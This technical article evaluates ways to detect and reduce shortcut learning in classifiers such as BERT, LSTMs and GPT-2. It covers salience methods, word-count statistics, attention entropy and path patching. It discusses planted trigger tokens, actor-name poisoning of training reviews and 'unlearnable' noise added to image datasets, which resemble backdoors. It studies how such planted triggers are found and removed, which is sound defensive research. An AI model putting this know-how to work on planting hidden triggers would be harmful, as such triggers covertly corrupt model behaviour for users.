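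In the text "a slow #0 start but a wonderful contoken final hour", the inserted tokens #0 and contoken together determine the label. A method might give #0 a score of 0.9, "wonderful" 0.7, "slow" 0.4, contoken 0.3, and every other token less. The top two tokens are then #0 and "wonderful", so precision at 2 is 1/2. The second inserted token, contoken, is in fourth place, so the rank is 4. A perfect method would have a precision of 1 and a rank of 2.

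### Which method finds the tokens?

The table shows precision for networks that had learned the shortcuts, averaged over SST2, IMDB and Toxicity. Integrated gradients used a mask token as the baseline for BERT and zeros for the LSTM. LIME used 3,000 copies of each text.

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
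|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

For BERT, the simplest method, the gradient norm, performed best. Its precision was at least 0.99 in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Its lowest precision was 0.87, for the token-in-context shortcut in the long IMDB reviews. Rounded to the nearest whole number, its mean rank was 1 for single tokens and 2 for pairs, the best possible values.

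The methods rank very differently for the LSTM than for BERT. On SST2 with a single token, gradient times input scored 1.00 for the LSTM but 0.29 for BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy.

A method that reliably finds a single-token shortcut can still fail when the shortcut involves two tokens. On IMDB, gradient times input had a precision of 1.00 for the LSTM with the single-token shortcut, but only 0.35 with the token-in-context shortcut, where its mean rank was 212. Precision can also understate failures that mean rank makes clear. For BERT on the same token-in-context shortcut, LIME had a precision of 0.77 but a mean rank of 97. It usually ranked at least one of the two tokens near the top, but often ranked the other so low that a developer would never see it.

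A low score doesn't always mean the method failed, because the network may have ignored one of the tokens. The gradient norm scored almost exactly 0.5 for the LSTM on most of the two-token shortcuts, which is the score for always finding one token and missing the other. That result would be correct if the LSTM ignored contoken, and the accuracy checks can't rule that out. On Toxicity, integrated gradients and LIME each found the two tokens at least 95% of the time in some configuration, so the LSTM must have responded to both. On IMDB, no method scored above 0.73, and it isn't clear whether the methods missed a token the LSTM used or the LSTM ignored one.

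### From a list of numbers to one score

In the standard version of BERT, the gradient for one token has 768 components, and the way a method reduces them to one number can reverse the ranking. Here is an invented example with two components:

| Token | Gradient | Embedding | L2 norm | L1 norm | Mean | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #0 | (3, −4) | (4, 3) | 5 | 7 | −0.5 | 0 |
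| dull | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 1.4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The L1 norm sums the absolute values of the components. Both norms rank #0 first, while the mean and gradient times input rank "dull" first because the large positive and negative components for #0 cancel.

The two norms gave the same results for BERT, but the mean of the components scored only between 0.34 and 0.46. BERT's architecture may explain the low scores, though Bastings and colleagues don't discuss this. Before its first layer, BERT subtracts the average of each token vector's components from every component. Adding the same amount to every component therefore doesn't change the output, so the components of the gradient must add up to zero. If the researchers took gradients at the embeddings, as is usual, the mean was only rounding error, with a more or less random sign.

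The scores fit this explanation if the rounding error is largest for tokens with large gradients. On SST2 with a single token, the mean put #0 or #1 first 41% of the time, and the mean rank was 12. SST2 texts are about 20 tokens long. If the token came last whenever it didn't come first, the mean rank would be

$$0.41 \times 1 + 0.59 \times 20 \approx 12.$$

The normalisation also rescales the vector to a standard size, so shrinking an embedding towards zero may change very little. This would explain why gradient times input does so badly for BERT, and why integrated gradients with a baseline of zero had the same precision as gradient times input in all nine tests.

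### Baselines and sample sizes

Integrated gradients needs a baseline that stands for missing information, and there is no obvious choice for text. These are the precision scores for BERT with three baselines:

| Baseline | SST2, single token | IMDB, single token | SST2, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Mask token | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Padding token | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

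The padding token was the best of the three in the first column and the worst in the other two. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

It also matters whether integrated gradients starts from the logit or the probability. With the mask token as the baseline, switching from logits to probabilities reduced precision from 0.70 to 0.28 for single tokens on Toxicity. The same switch hardly affects the other two gradient methods, and the chain rule shows why. If $p$ is the probability for a logit $f$, then

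$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for every token in the text, so it does not affect their ranking. But the factor varies from step to step along the path that integrated gradients follows, which gives some parts of the path more weight than others.

For LIME, the number of copies matters most. With 100 copies, it found the single token in Toxicity comments 67% of the time for BERT, compared with 98% for 1,000 copies and 100% for 3,000. An IMDB review has about 200 tokens, so 100 copies give the linear model fewer observations than it has weights to fit. How LIME hides tokens also matters. On SST2 with the token-in-context shortcut, precision was 0.88 when LIME replaced hidden tokens with the unknown-word token, 0.62 when it used the mask token and 0.63 when it deleted them. Bastings and colleagues point out that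 the unknown-word token appeared during BERT's fine-tuning, but the mask token did not.

A developer looking for an unknown shortcut can't tell which of these settings is right. Bastings and colleagues propose first inserting a known shortcut of the suspected type, choosing the method that finds it, and then applying that method to the real problem. Their results come from a single training run per network, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. The results also cover only English tasks with two labels and two networks, the larger of which was a 2018 model with 109 million parameters, so any recommendation based on them has to be narrow.

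### Do the results hold for newer language models?

Researchers still use salience methods on large language models. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a 2026 survey, presents the gradient norm, gradient times input and integrated gradients as ways to measure a token's influence. Tests on large language models differ from the one with #0 and #1, and their results don't all agree.

The closest study is *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025), which tested GPT-2, a 2019 model, with actors' names as the inserted tokens. One name indicated a positive review and another a negative one. When about 0.3% of the training reviews contained these names, inserting the name that indicated the opposite sentiment into a test review reduced accuracy by 33 percentage points on average.

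The researchers then took 1,000 positive reviews and scored the name in each one twice, once with the actor associated with negative reviews and once with a random name. This is a stricter test than precision, because a method that gives every name a high score will fail it. LIME separated the two kinds of name better than integrated gradients did. A new method that traces the output of individual attention heads back to the tokens matched LIME on one measure of separation and did better on another. It needed one run of the network instead of 3,000. The comparison did not include the gradient norm.

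In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) tested six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families. They put the decisive clue in the prompt instead of the training data. For example, a prompt might show "aa" becoming "aaaa" and "hh" becoming "hhhh", which fits both "add two letters" and "double the letters". One more example, "vvv" becoming "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. A good method should give this example one of the two highest scores.

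The gradient norm often did better than integrated gradients, as it had for BERT. But gradient methods generally did worse on larger models, and no method was reliable across all tasks and models. Some often failed even when the model only had to look up a value in the prompt. Removing each example and measuring the change in the output worked best overall. Ye and colleagues treat this result mainly as a check on the design, since the tasks can't be solved without the decisive example.

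By contrast, *GrAInS* (2025) found that integrated gradients gave the most reliable salience scores for both language models and vision-language models. It used the scores to choose tokens for steering, which means adjusting a model's internal activations while it runs. The best method may therefore depend on what the scores are used for.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compared integrated gradients with the actual effect of editing tokens in two newer models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Agreement was weaker when the comparison included every token, probably because most tokens have low scores that are mostly noise. This matters less for finding a shortcut, which depends only on the highest-ranked tokens.

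Without an inserted token, it is hard to tell which method is right. The usual check removes the highest-scoring tokens and measures the change in the output, but *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that a method's score can improve simply because the altered text keeps more information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that gradients describe the effect of tiny changes, while people want to know about large ones, such as removing a word, and that methods that do remove words give the model text unlike anything it was trained on. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) tries to avoid such unfamiliar text by replacing the highlighted tokens with fluent alternatives. Repeating the test with #0 and #1 on a current model would avoid much of this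 difficulty, because the researcher knows the right answer in advance.

### What if nobody knows what to look for?

Researchers who inserted #0 recognise it when a method highlights it, but a developer usually doesn't know what the shortcut is and may be looking at examples that don't contain it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with image classifiers. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they marked one class with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

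They also trained normal networks that did not rely on any of these marks. A network counted as relying on a mark if adding the mark to other images changed the prediction to the marked class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time. They then ran both kinds of network on images with the tag and measured the similarity between each salience map and an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match.

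| Method | Hands, network relies on tag | Hands, network ignores tag | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image. On the dog photographs, all three methods highlighted the tag about as strongly in networks that ignored it as in networks that relied on it. A developer who saw these maps would wrongly conclude that a network that ignored the tag had learned a shortcut.

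The precision scores of Bastings and colleagues can't reveal this kind of error, because they come only from networks that use the tokens. The gradient norm might rank #0 first partly because #0 is an unusual token. One could check this by training a network on data in which #0 and #1 appear independently of the label, then measuring how often the gradient norm still ranks them first.

A salience map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether a network that relies on tags would still produce odd maps for ordinary images. They conclude that it doesn't, but their numbers are hard to interpret. For the three methods above, the similarity between maps from networks that do and don't rely on tags was only 0.32 to 0.42, so the maps did differ. However, a developer normally has only one network, and so has no other maps to compare. The methods were also poor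 at revealing reliance on the blurred background, even when the blur was present and the researchers knew about it.

In a user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. The median rating for a classifier that relied on a shortcut was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among people who also saw SmoothGrad maps. The maps made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the classifier, even after researchers warned them about possible shortcuts. The only group that gave it a median rating below 3 had been warned and used a method that tests a network for a concept the user names in advance.

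*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether a method can detect unknown shortcuts, and its conclusions about some methods are more favorable.

### Why did one test find the token only 12% of the time?

*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* reports a much worse result for text. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on SST2 after adding "dragon" to positive reviews and "lizard" to negative ones in 30% of the training examples. The gradient ranked the inserted word first in 12.1% of cases, and integrated gradients in 13.5%.

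Bastings and colleagues blame the configuration, which reduced each gradient to the mean of its components. This probably explains part of the difference, but the same configuration scored 0.41 in their own test with a single token on SST2. The rest may come from the data. "Dragon" and "lizard" were redundant tokens, so BERT could often reach the right label without them. When it did not rely on them, a low score for the inserted word would be correct.

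The researchers wanted to show the advantage of looking for suspicious words in the training data instead of the test example. For each test review, the most successful version of their method finds the training reviews whose BERT representations are most and least similar to that of the test review. It then trains a simple word-count classifier to tell these two groups apart and reports the word with the largest weight. This word was "dragon" or "lizard" in 99.0% of cases.

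This figure doesn't prove that BERT relied on the words, because the most similar and least similar reviews probably come mostly from opposite classes. "Dragon" is common in one class and nearly absent from the other, so it would separate the groups even if BERT ignored it.

The approach also did well on a natural shortcut, the numerical ratings in IMDB reviews. The researchers first confirmed that BERT used these ratings by changing each one to the opposite extreme, which reversed 38% of its predictions. A number from 1 to 10 was among the five highest-scoring tokens in 64% of reviews for the gradient and 78% for integrated gradients. The best combined methods reached 98% to 99%.

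In a small study, nine graduate students tried to identify words that the researchers had planted. They succeeded 31.6% of the time with integrated gradients and 47.0% of the time with a method that highlights words in influential training examples. When they saw the influential examples without highlighting, they succeeded only 3.7% of the time and mostly gave up early.

### Looking for patterns across many texts

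A single highlighted word is weak evidence, because any review has some word with the highest score. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, look for words that a network highlights again and again. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Score every token in each text with the gradient norm.
2. Represent each text by its five highest-scoring tokens and their scores.
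3. Use a standard clustering algorithm to group texts with similar representations.
4. Read the highest-scoring tokens in each group.

A test of the algorithm used SST2 with a token-in-context shortcut that BERT had learned perfectly. Among the test examples that BERT assigned to one class, 227 contained the complete shortcut. The algorithm divided the examples into three groups. One group contained all 227 and no other examples, so its precision and recall (the share of the 227 that ended up in the group) were both 1.00.

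But clustering the texts by BERT's own summary encoding, the vector from which it predicts the label, gave the same perfect result without salience scores. Salience scores showed a benefit only with a natural shortcut. Ebert and colleagues took 2,500 IMDB reviews that BERT had classified as negative and looked for a cluster made up of the 245 that contained a numerical rating.

| What the clustering used | Inserted tokens, precision | Inserted tokens, recall | Ratings, precision | Ratings, recall |
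|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five highest-scoring tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| BERT's summary encoding | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Average embedding | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Clustering the reviews by salience made the pattern easy to notice. The top terms in most clusters were words like "terrible" and "boring", but in one they were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". That cluster contained half of the reviews with ratings. The rest were scattered across the other clusters, mostly because the gradient norm ranked at most one digit among their top five tokens. Integrated gradients did badly on this task, as the earlier results for BERT suggested it might.

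The procedure also found a pattern that nobody had inserted. In the Toxicity dataset, every comment in one dense group was non-toxic and began with "redirect talk:". Comments with this opening make up more than 1% of the test set.

Clustering therefore helps a developer who doesn't know what to look for, but only if the texts contain the shortcut. It also repeats any false alarms from the salience method, so the developer still has to edit the text and see whether the prediction changes. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* includes such a check for a classifier of offensive tweets, after its methods had picked out several harmless words and punctuation marks. Masking "the" reversed the prediction in 12.7% of the tweets that contained it, compared with 1.8% for a random token.

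## Can the shortcut be found in the data or inside the network?

Salience methods need a trained network and a text that contains the token. A developer who distrusts a dataset can check it before training by counting how often each word occurs with each label. Someone who has the network's weights can trace how information from the token reaches the answer.

### Counting words and labels

Mateos Salles and colleagues define a spurious token by its conditional entropy, which is the uncertainty about the label $y$ that remains once we know that a text contains the token $t$:

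$$H(y\mid t) = -\sum_y p(y\mid t)\,\log_2 p(y\mid t).$$

With two labels, the conditional entropy of the label given a token is 0 bits if the token always occurs with the same label and 1 bit if it occurs equally often with both. By this definition, a token is spurious if its conditional entropy is far below that of other tokens.

An older measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how common a label is among texts with the token and among all texts:

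$$\text{PMI}(t,y) = \log_2\frac{p(y\mid t)}{p(y)}.$$

The table shows both measures for four invented words in a dataset with two equally common labels. The last column gives a third measure, the z-statistic.

| Word | Texts with the word | Texts with its more common label | Conditional entropy | PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted token | 100 | 98 | 0.14 | 0.97 | 9.6 |
| Ordinary word | 100 | 55 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 1.0 |
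| Rare word | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Very common word | 10,000 | 5,500 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 10.0 |

Conditional entropy and PMI both separate the inserted token from the ordinary word. But they rank the rare word as more suspicious than the inserted token, even though any word that occurs twice has a 50% chance of getting the same label both times.

The usual remedy is to ignore rare words. Mateos Salles and colleagues left out tokens that occurred in fewer than 50 examples and found almost no tokens with low conditional entropy in four clean datasets. The same cutoff could exclude the dates they inserted. If 12,500 reviews each contain one of about 73,000 possible dates, almost no date occurs more than twice. Counting the pieces of each date, such as "07", would work better because the pieces recur.

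The z-statistic takes frequency into account directly. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, calculate it as

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of the word's $n$ occurrences that have the label and $p_0$ is the share expected by chance. Testing thousands of words produces some high values by luck, so they raise the threshold accordingly. For the 28,000 words in the inference dataset SNLI, a word needs a z of about 5.

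The inserted token passes easily, but so does the very common word, which has only a slight skew. Gardner and colleagues consider this correct. They argue that no single word should predict the label in a test of language understanding, so even "amazing" is an artifact in film reviews, because a competent reader knows it can appear in a negative one. This standard is reasonable for judging whether a dataset tests comprehension, but it is less useful for finding an inserted token, because it will also flag most ordinary sentiment words.

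The list also gets longer as the dataset grows, because collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier to detect without reducing it. Gardner and colleagues model biased data collection as a person who discards an example with probability $r$ when a word appears with the "wrong" label. The word then appears with its favoured label in a fraction $1/(2-r)$ of cases. If $r$ is 10%, that fraction is 52.6%, and the word reaches a z of 5 after about 9,000 occurrences.

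Slight skews can still affect a model. Gardner and colleagues gave trained models one-word inputs and compared words with high and low z-statistics. On SNLI, the high-z words, which included "for" and "to", raised the average probability of their associated label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the low-z words did. The effect may be smaller in full sentences, because one-word inputs are very unlike the training data.

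The test can also miss a shortcut because it is too rare. A token that always has the same label has a z of $\sqrt{n}$, so it needs about 25 occurrences to reach the threshold. In Eshuijs and colleagues' experiment with actors' names, names that appeared in 0.1% of the 24,862 training reviews (about 25) already had a substantial effect on GPT-2. When only 80% of a name's occurrences had the associated label, accuracy still fell by 4 points on reviews where the name conflicted with the content. With 25 occurrences, such a name has a z of 3, well below the threshold.

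### Why single-word counts miss an ordered pair

For 1,000 synthetic film reviews with the ordered-pair shortcut of Bastings and colleagues, the counts would be roughly as follows:

| Pattern | Negative | Positive | Conditional entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains #0 | 500 | 500 | 1 |
| Contains #1 | 500 | 500 | 1 |
| #0 comes before #1 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| #1 comes before #0 | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Each token alone has a PMI of zero, so it looks like a neutral word. The lone tokens in unmodified reviews don't change this, since those reviews also have both labels. The token-in-context shortcut is partly visible, because a developer would find #0 but miss the condition that activates it. If half of the reviews with #0 also contain contoken, about 75% of the reviews with #0 will have label 0, but contoken will occur equally often with both labels.

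Counting ordered pairs solves the problem in principle. A vocabulary of 28,000 words has 784 million ordered pairs, but this raises the z threshold only from about 5 to 6.7, so a perfectly reliable pair needs about 45 occurrences instead of 25. Computation is the greater difficulty, and it becomes impractical for patterns of three or more words.

Ravuru and Srivastava avoid an exhaustive search by having a language model read sample texts and propose patterns. The model writes each pattern as a short program expression that is true or false for any text, so a computer can count the matching texts across the whole dataset. Such an expression can describe word order, text length or a combination of words. Ravuru and Srivastava compared this method with PMI on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which mentions of certain identity groups correlate with toxicity. The ten words with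 the highest PMI were all insults and revealed none of the eight annotated groups, while the proposed patterns revealed six. The method depends on the language model noticing a pattern in the samples, and it can't find shortcuts that can't be written as a simple expression, such as writing style.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tested 13 word patterns strongly linked to the label on SST2 and IMDB, and BERT relied on none of them. They point out that reviews express their label through sentiment words. If a rewrite removes one such word but keeps the review's meaning, BERT presumably still has enough other evidence to give the same answer.

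### Training a network that is too simple for the task

A different check on the data needs no list of patterns. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2024), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, train a linear classifier or a two-layer network on a suspect image dataset. Such simple models can't fit ordinary photographs well, so if training accuracy is above 70%, the researchers conclude that someone has altered the data. These are some of their results for CIFAR-10:

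| Training pictures | Linear classifier | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.5% | 57.3% |
| One random noise pattern per class | 100% | 99.1% |
| One error-minimising pattern per class | 100% | 99.7% |
| Error-maximising noise | 82.5% | 97.5% |
| Noise designed to withstand adversarial training | 78.5% | 99.4% |

When every picture in a class has the same noise pattern, a linear classifier can compare each picture with the ten patterns and choose the best match. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for random patterns, this classifies every training picture correctly with probability at least

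$$1 - NC\left(2e^{-d\epsilon^2/18} + e^{-d/32}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of pictures, $C$ the number of classes, $d$ the number of values in a picture and $\epsilon$ the size of the noise. With the values for CIFAR-10, the formula gives a large negative number, so it guarantees nothing. The experiment is more convincing, because a classifier built from the patterns got 49,963 of 50,000 pictures right.

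The linear classifier missed two kinds of noise on CIFAR-100, where its accuracy was about 40%, but the two-layer network detected both. Zhu and colleagues could not use a three-layer network because it also fits clean pictures too well. Neither model raised a false alarm at the 70% threshold, but the researchers tested only three clean datasets.

For partly altered data, they used a related test. They added a large constant to every pixel value in the training pictures, which disrupts the ordinary features, and then checked accuracy on pictures without the constant. The test detected all five kinds of noise they tried when 60% of the pictures had noise, but only two when 40% did.

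The 70% threshold wouldn't work for film reviews, because a linear classifier that counts words already does well on clean reviews. A closer equivalent would be to let the classifier use only two words. If every review contained a redundant #0 or #1, those two tokens would be enough for 100% accuracy, and no ordinary pair of words should come close. But with overriding tokens in one sixth of the reviews, the same classifier would be only about 58% accurate.

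### Attention entropy

BERT and GPT-2 are transformers, a type of network whose layers contain attention heads. At each position in a text, a head assigns a weight to every token it can use, and the weights add up to 1. It then combines information from those tokens in these proportions. If the weights are $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the attention entropy is

$$-\sum_i a_i\log_2 a_i.$$

It is zero if all the weight is on one token and $\log_2 n$ if the head spreads it evenly over $n$ tokens.

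Mateos Salles and colleagues reasoned that a network that relies on an inserted token will concentrate its attention there. They measured the entropy of one head in their smallest model, comparing a positive review that contained dates with a negative review that had none:

| LoRA rank | Inserted dates | Entropy, review with dates | Entropy, review without dates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one | 6.63 | 7.58 | 87% |
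| 1 | 10% of length | 6.90 | 7.60 | 91% |
| 64 | one | 7.05 | 7.62 | 92% |
| 64 | 10% of length | 7.21 | 7.65 | 94% |

One proposal is that developers should investigate a dataset if one class's entropy is consistently below 95% of the other's.

All four rows compare the same two reviews, so we can't estimate from them how often the rule would raise a false alarm. The reviews also differ in content and length. The one with a single date has about 190 tokens, and the other has about 300. A head that spread its attention evenly would have entropies of about 7.6 and 8.2, a ratio of 92%. The rule would signal a shortcut even though no token received extra attention.

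The ratios also don't match the researchers' own measure of reliance. They report that, with one inserted token per marked review, this model relies on the token more at higher ranks. If lower entropy indicated reliance, the ratio should be lower at rank 64 than at rank 1, but it is higher.

A researcher could estimate the false-alarm rate by fine-tuning many models on clean data and counting how often one class's entropy falls below 95% of the other's. Dividing each entropy by $\log_2 n$ would remove most of the effect of length. The rate would also depend on how many heads the developer checks. If each of 100 independent heads had a 5% chance of a false alarm, more than 99% of clean models would have at least one. Comparing the same review with and without the date would be a much better test, but the developer would already have to suspect that the date is the shortcut.

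Another problem is that a head can attend to a token without affecting the answer. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) studied Laya, a model that chooses between options that each have a name and a description. When the names were moved onto the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version still followed the name in 59% of questions. The rank correlation between attention to the names and contribution to the shortcut was 0.73 across layers but 0.01 across individual heads, so attention was a fair guide to which layers mattered but not to which heads did.

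### Attention heads that read the shortcut

Researchers can test a head's influence by changing its output and measuring the effect on the answer. Eshuijs and colleagues did this in GPT-2 after training it on their reviews with actors' names. Their method, path patching, has three steps:

1. Run the model on a review with the shortcut name and record the difference between the logits of the two labels.
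2. Run it on the same review with a random name of the same length and gender, and store the output of every component.
3. Run the first review again with one component's output replaced by its stored value, and measure how far the logit difference moves.

Three attention heads in the last two layers, which Eshuijs and colleagues call label heads, had most of the direct influence on the answer. They attended more to shortcut names than to random ones and pushed the answer towards the associated label. The label heads depended mainly on the feed-forward parts of earlier layers, especially the first layer. These parts process each position separately and apparently add information about the actor to the name.

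Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the model decides before it has processed the whole review. This is true in the limited sense that, in GPT-2, the information stored at a name can depend only on the text up to that point, and the label heads use that information directly. But those heads act at the end of the prompt, where the model can access the whole review, so other components can still use the rest of the text.

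The researchers also measured how much of the shortcut these components explain. They took reviews with random names and inserted only the signals that pass from the first feed-forward layer through the label heads when the negative actor is present. This reproduced 57% of the effect of the actor's name on positive reviews and 69% of its effect on negative ones. Disabling the label heads reduced the average loss caused by a misleading name from 30 points to 6, so the heads are important, but the name also affects predictions through other parts of the network.

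This led to Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), the salience method that they compared with LIME. It first selects the set $\mathcal{H}$ of heads whose output strongly favours one label. The score of token $i$ is then

$$\text{HTA}_i = \sum_{(l,h)\in\mathcal{H}} A_i^{l,h}\cdot \text{LD}\!\left(x_i^{l-1}W^{l,h}\right).$$

Here $A_i^{l,h}$ is the attention weight from the end of the prompt to token $i$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, and $x_i^{l-1}$ is the information stored at that token's position. The matrix $W^{l,h}$ converts this information into the head's output, and LD is the resulting logit difference. Suppose an actor's name has an attention weight of 0.4 in one head and a logit difference of 5 towards "negative". Its score is 0.4 × 5 = 2. If the word "boring" has a weight of 0.1 and a logit difference of 3, its score is 0.3.

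The position HTA highlights may not be where the evidence came from. In the rating "4/10", HTA scores "10" higher than "4", because the model can't interpret the rating until it has read both numbers. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that a model that reads a sentence properly might store its conclusion at the final full stop, which HTA would then highlight. They used only actors' names to test whether HTA can detect inserted shortcuts.

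GPT-2's reliance on a few heads may not be typical. In Laya, the largest effect of any single head was under 9 points, and the ten most important heads accounted for only 29% of the summed effect. Khan and colleagues had more success blocking the connections from each option to its own name in four consecutive layers near the middle of the network. This reduced the share of answers that followed a misplaced name from 67% to 16% and barely changed accuracy when the names were correct. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) also locates shortcut behaviour in middle-to-late attention layers, in models that answer negated prompts wrongly.

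A network can also keep a pathway that it seldom uses. Khan and colleagues trained other versions of Laya on examples with shuffled names, and these versions usually followed the description. When the researchers blocked the descriptions, the models went back to following misplaced names in 56% to 58% of cases. They could still read the names, but the descriptions normally outweighed them. Finding a pathway for the token therefore doesn't show how the network will answer when the content is also available.

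### Which layers does the shortcut affect?

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much different parts of image networks contribute to the loss of accuracy on clean pictures. For one shortcut, which closely resembles an inserted token, they blended a handwritten digit into the corner of CIFAR-10 pictures. The digit matched the class in nearly all the training pictures and was random in the clean version. In other experiments, the shortcut was the background behind a bird or the gender of a person whose hair colour the network had to identify.

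They divided each network into six blocks, the last of which was the final linear layer. They then trained pairs of networks side by side, with some blocks learning from clean pictures and the others from pictures with the shortcut. This gives two measures:

- **Encoding** is the share of the damage that disappears when one more block, counting from the input, learns from clean pictures.
- **Forgetting** is the share of the damage that appears when one more block, counting from the input, learns from pictures with the shortcut while the later blocks learn from clean ones.

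The table shows both for DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer:

| Block | Digit, encoding | Digit, forgetting | Gender, encoding | Gender, forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| 3 | 40% | 2% | 9% | 2% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% | 19% | 2% |
| 5 | 4% | 11% | 59% | 11% |
| 6 | 0% | 81% | 7% | 85% |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mainly encode the spurious feature and deep layers mainly forget the core one. This describes the digit well but not gender, which is encoded mostly in the fifth block, and the other three architectures show the same pattern. A more accurate summary is that networks encode a shortcut at whatever depth they can recognise it, early for a simple mark and late for a complex attribute.

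"Forgetting" is also a misleading name for what happens in the last block. The digit shortcut raised the network's error on clean pictures from 3.4% to 17.5%. Most of this increase (the 81% in the table) disappears if the first five blocks learn from pictures with the shortcut and only the final layer learns from clean ones, which would bring the error down to about 6%. The earlier blocks must therefore still represent most of what the network needs to recognise the object, but the final layer doesn't use it.

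No single block explained the whole effect in any of the four architectures. Changing one block at a time in DeiT-Ti gave separate contributions that added up to about 150% for encoding but only 3% for forgetting. The blocks evidently compensate for one another, so testing them individually is a poor way to understand the network.

These results concern vision only, and results for text may differ. Tsoy and Konstantinov also measured how training with the cue changes each part of the network, whereas the work on GPT-2 and Laya traced how a trained network processes a cue.

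### What does the investigator need to have?

The methods depend on very different starting points:

| Method | Training data | Network's weights | Clean data | A suspect token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | yes | no | no | no |
| Simple network | yes | no | to set the threshold | no |
| Attention entropy | labelled texts are enough | yes | to set the threshold | no |
| Path patching | a few texts with the token | yes | no | yes |
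| HTA | a few texts with the token | yes | no | no |
| Training blocks separately | yes | must train new networks | yes | yes |

For a developer who has the training data, counting words is the easiest first step. In the single-token design, this would immediately reveal #0 and #1, since both are frequent and perfectly predictive. The developer can then edit some texts to check whether the network uses a suspect word. Path patching and block-by-block training explain a shortcut that someone has already found, so they are more useful for research than for detection.

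Someone who downloads a model without its training data has fewer ways to find a shortcut. HTA works without a list of suspected tokens, but like other salience methods, it can't find a token that is missing from the texts the investigator supplies.

A developer who fine-tunes a pretrained model might catch the shortcut during training. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a way to do this without knowing which token to suspect. The method assumes that the task is fairly complex and that the spurious feature is surprising to the pretrained model, so that it produces unusually large gradients. A new token with no prior link to sentiment fits the second assumption. A rating such as "3 out of 10" probably doesn't, because the model will have often seen low ratings alongside harsh reviews during pretraining.

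## What reduces reliance on the token?

A developer who knows that #0 and #1 reveal the label can delete them and train again. This works for redundant tokens, because deleting them restores the original dataset. It works less well for overriding tokens. In the single-token design of Bastings and colleagues, about one twelfth of the training examples would still have a label that contradicts the text. In other cases the developer doesn't know which token to delete, or can't delete it because it is an ordinary word. The alternatives are to change the data to make the token uninformative, rewrite the text, or change how the network trains.

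### Giving every label the same token

A token can't serve as a shortcut by itself if it appears equally often with every label. Mutual information measures how far a dataset is from this:

$$I(T;Y) = \sum_{t,y} p(t,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(t,y)}{p(t)\,p(y)}.$$

Here $T$ is whether a text contains the token and $Y$ is the text's label. Mutual information averages over all four combinations of $T$ and $Y$, including texts without the token, and is zero only if $T$ and $Y$ are independent.

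Suppose that 500 of 1,000 reviews are positive and that 200 of the positive ones contain "@". The developer inserts "@" into some negative reviews as well:

| Negative reviews with "@" | Positive share, reviews with "@" | Positive share, other reviews | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 37.5% | 0.236 bits |
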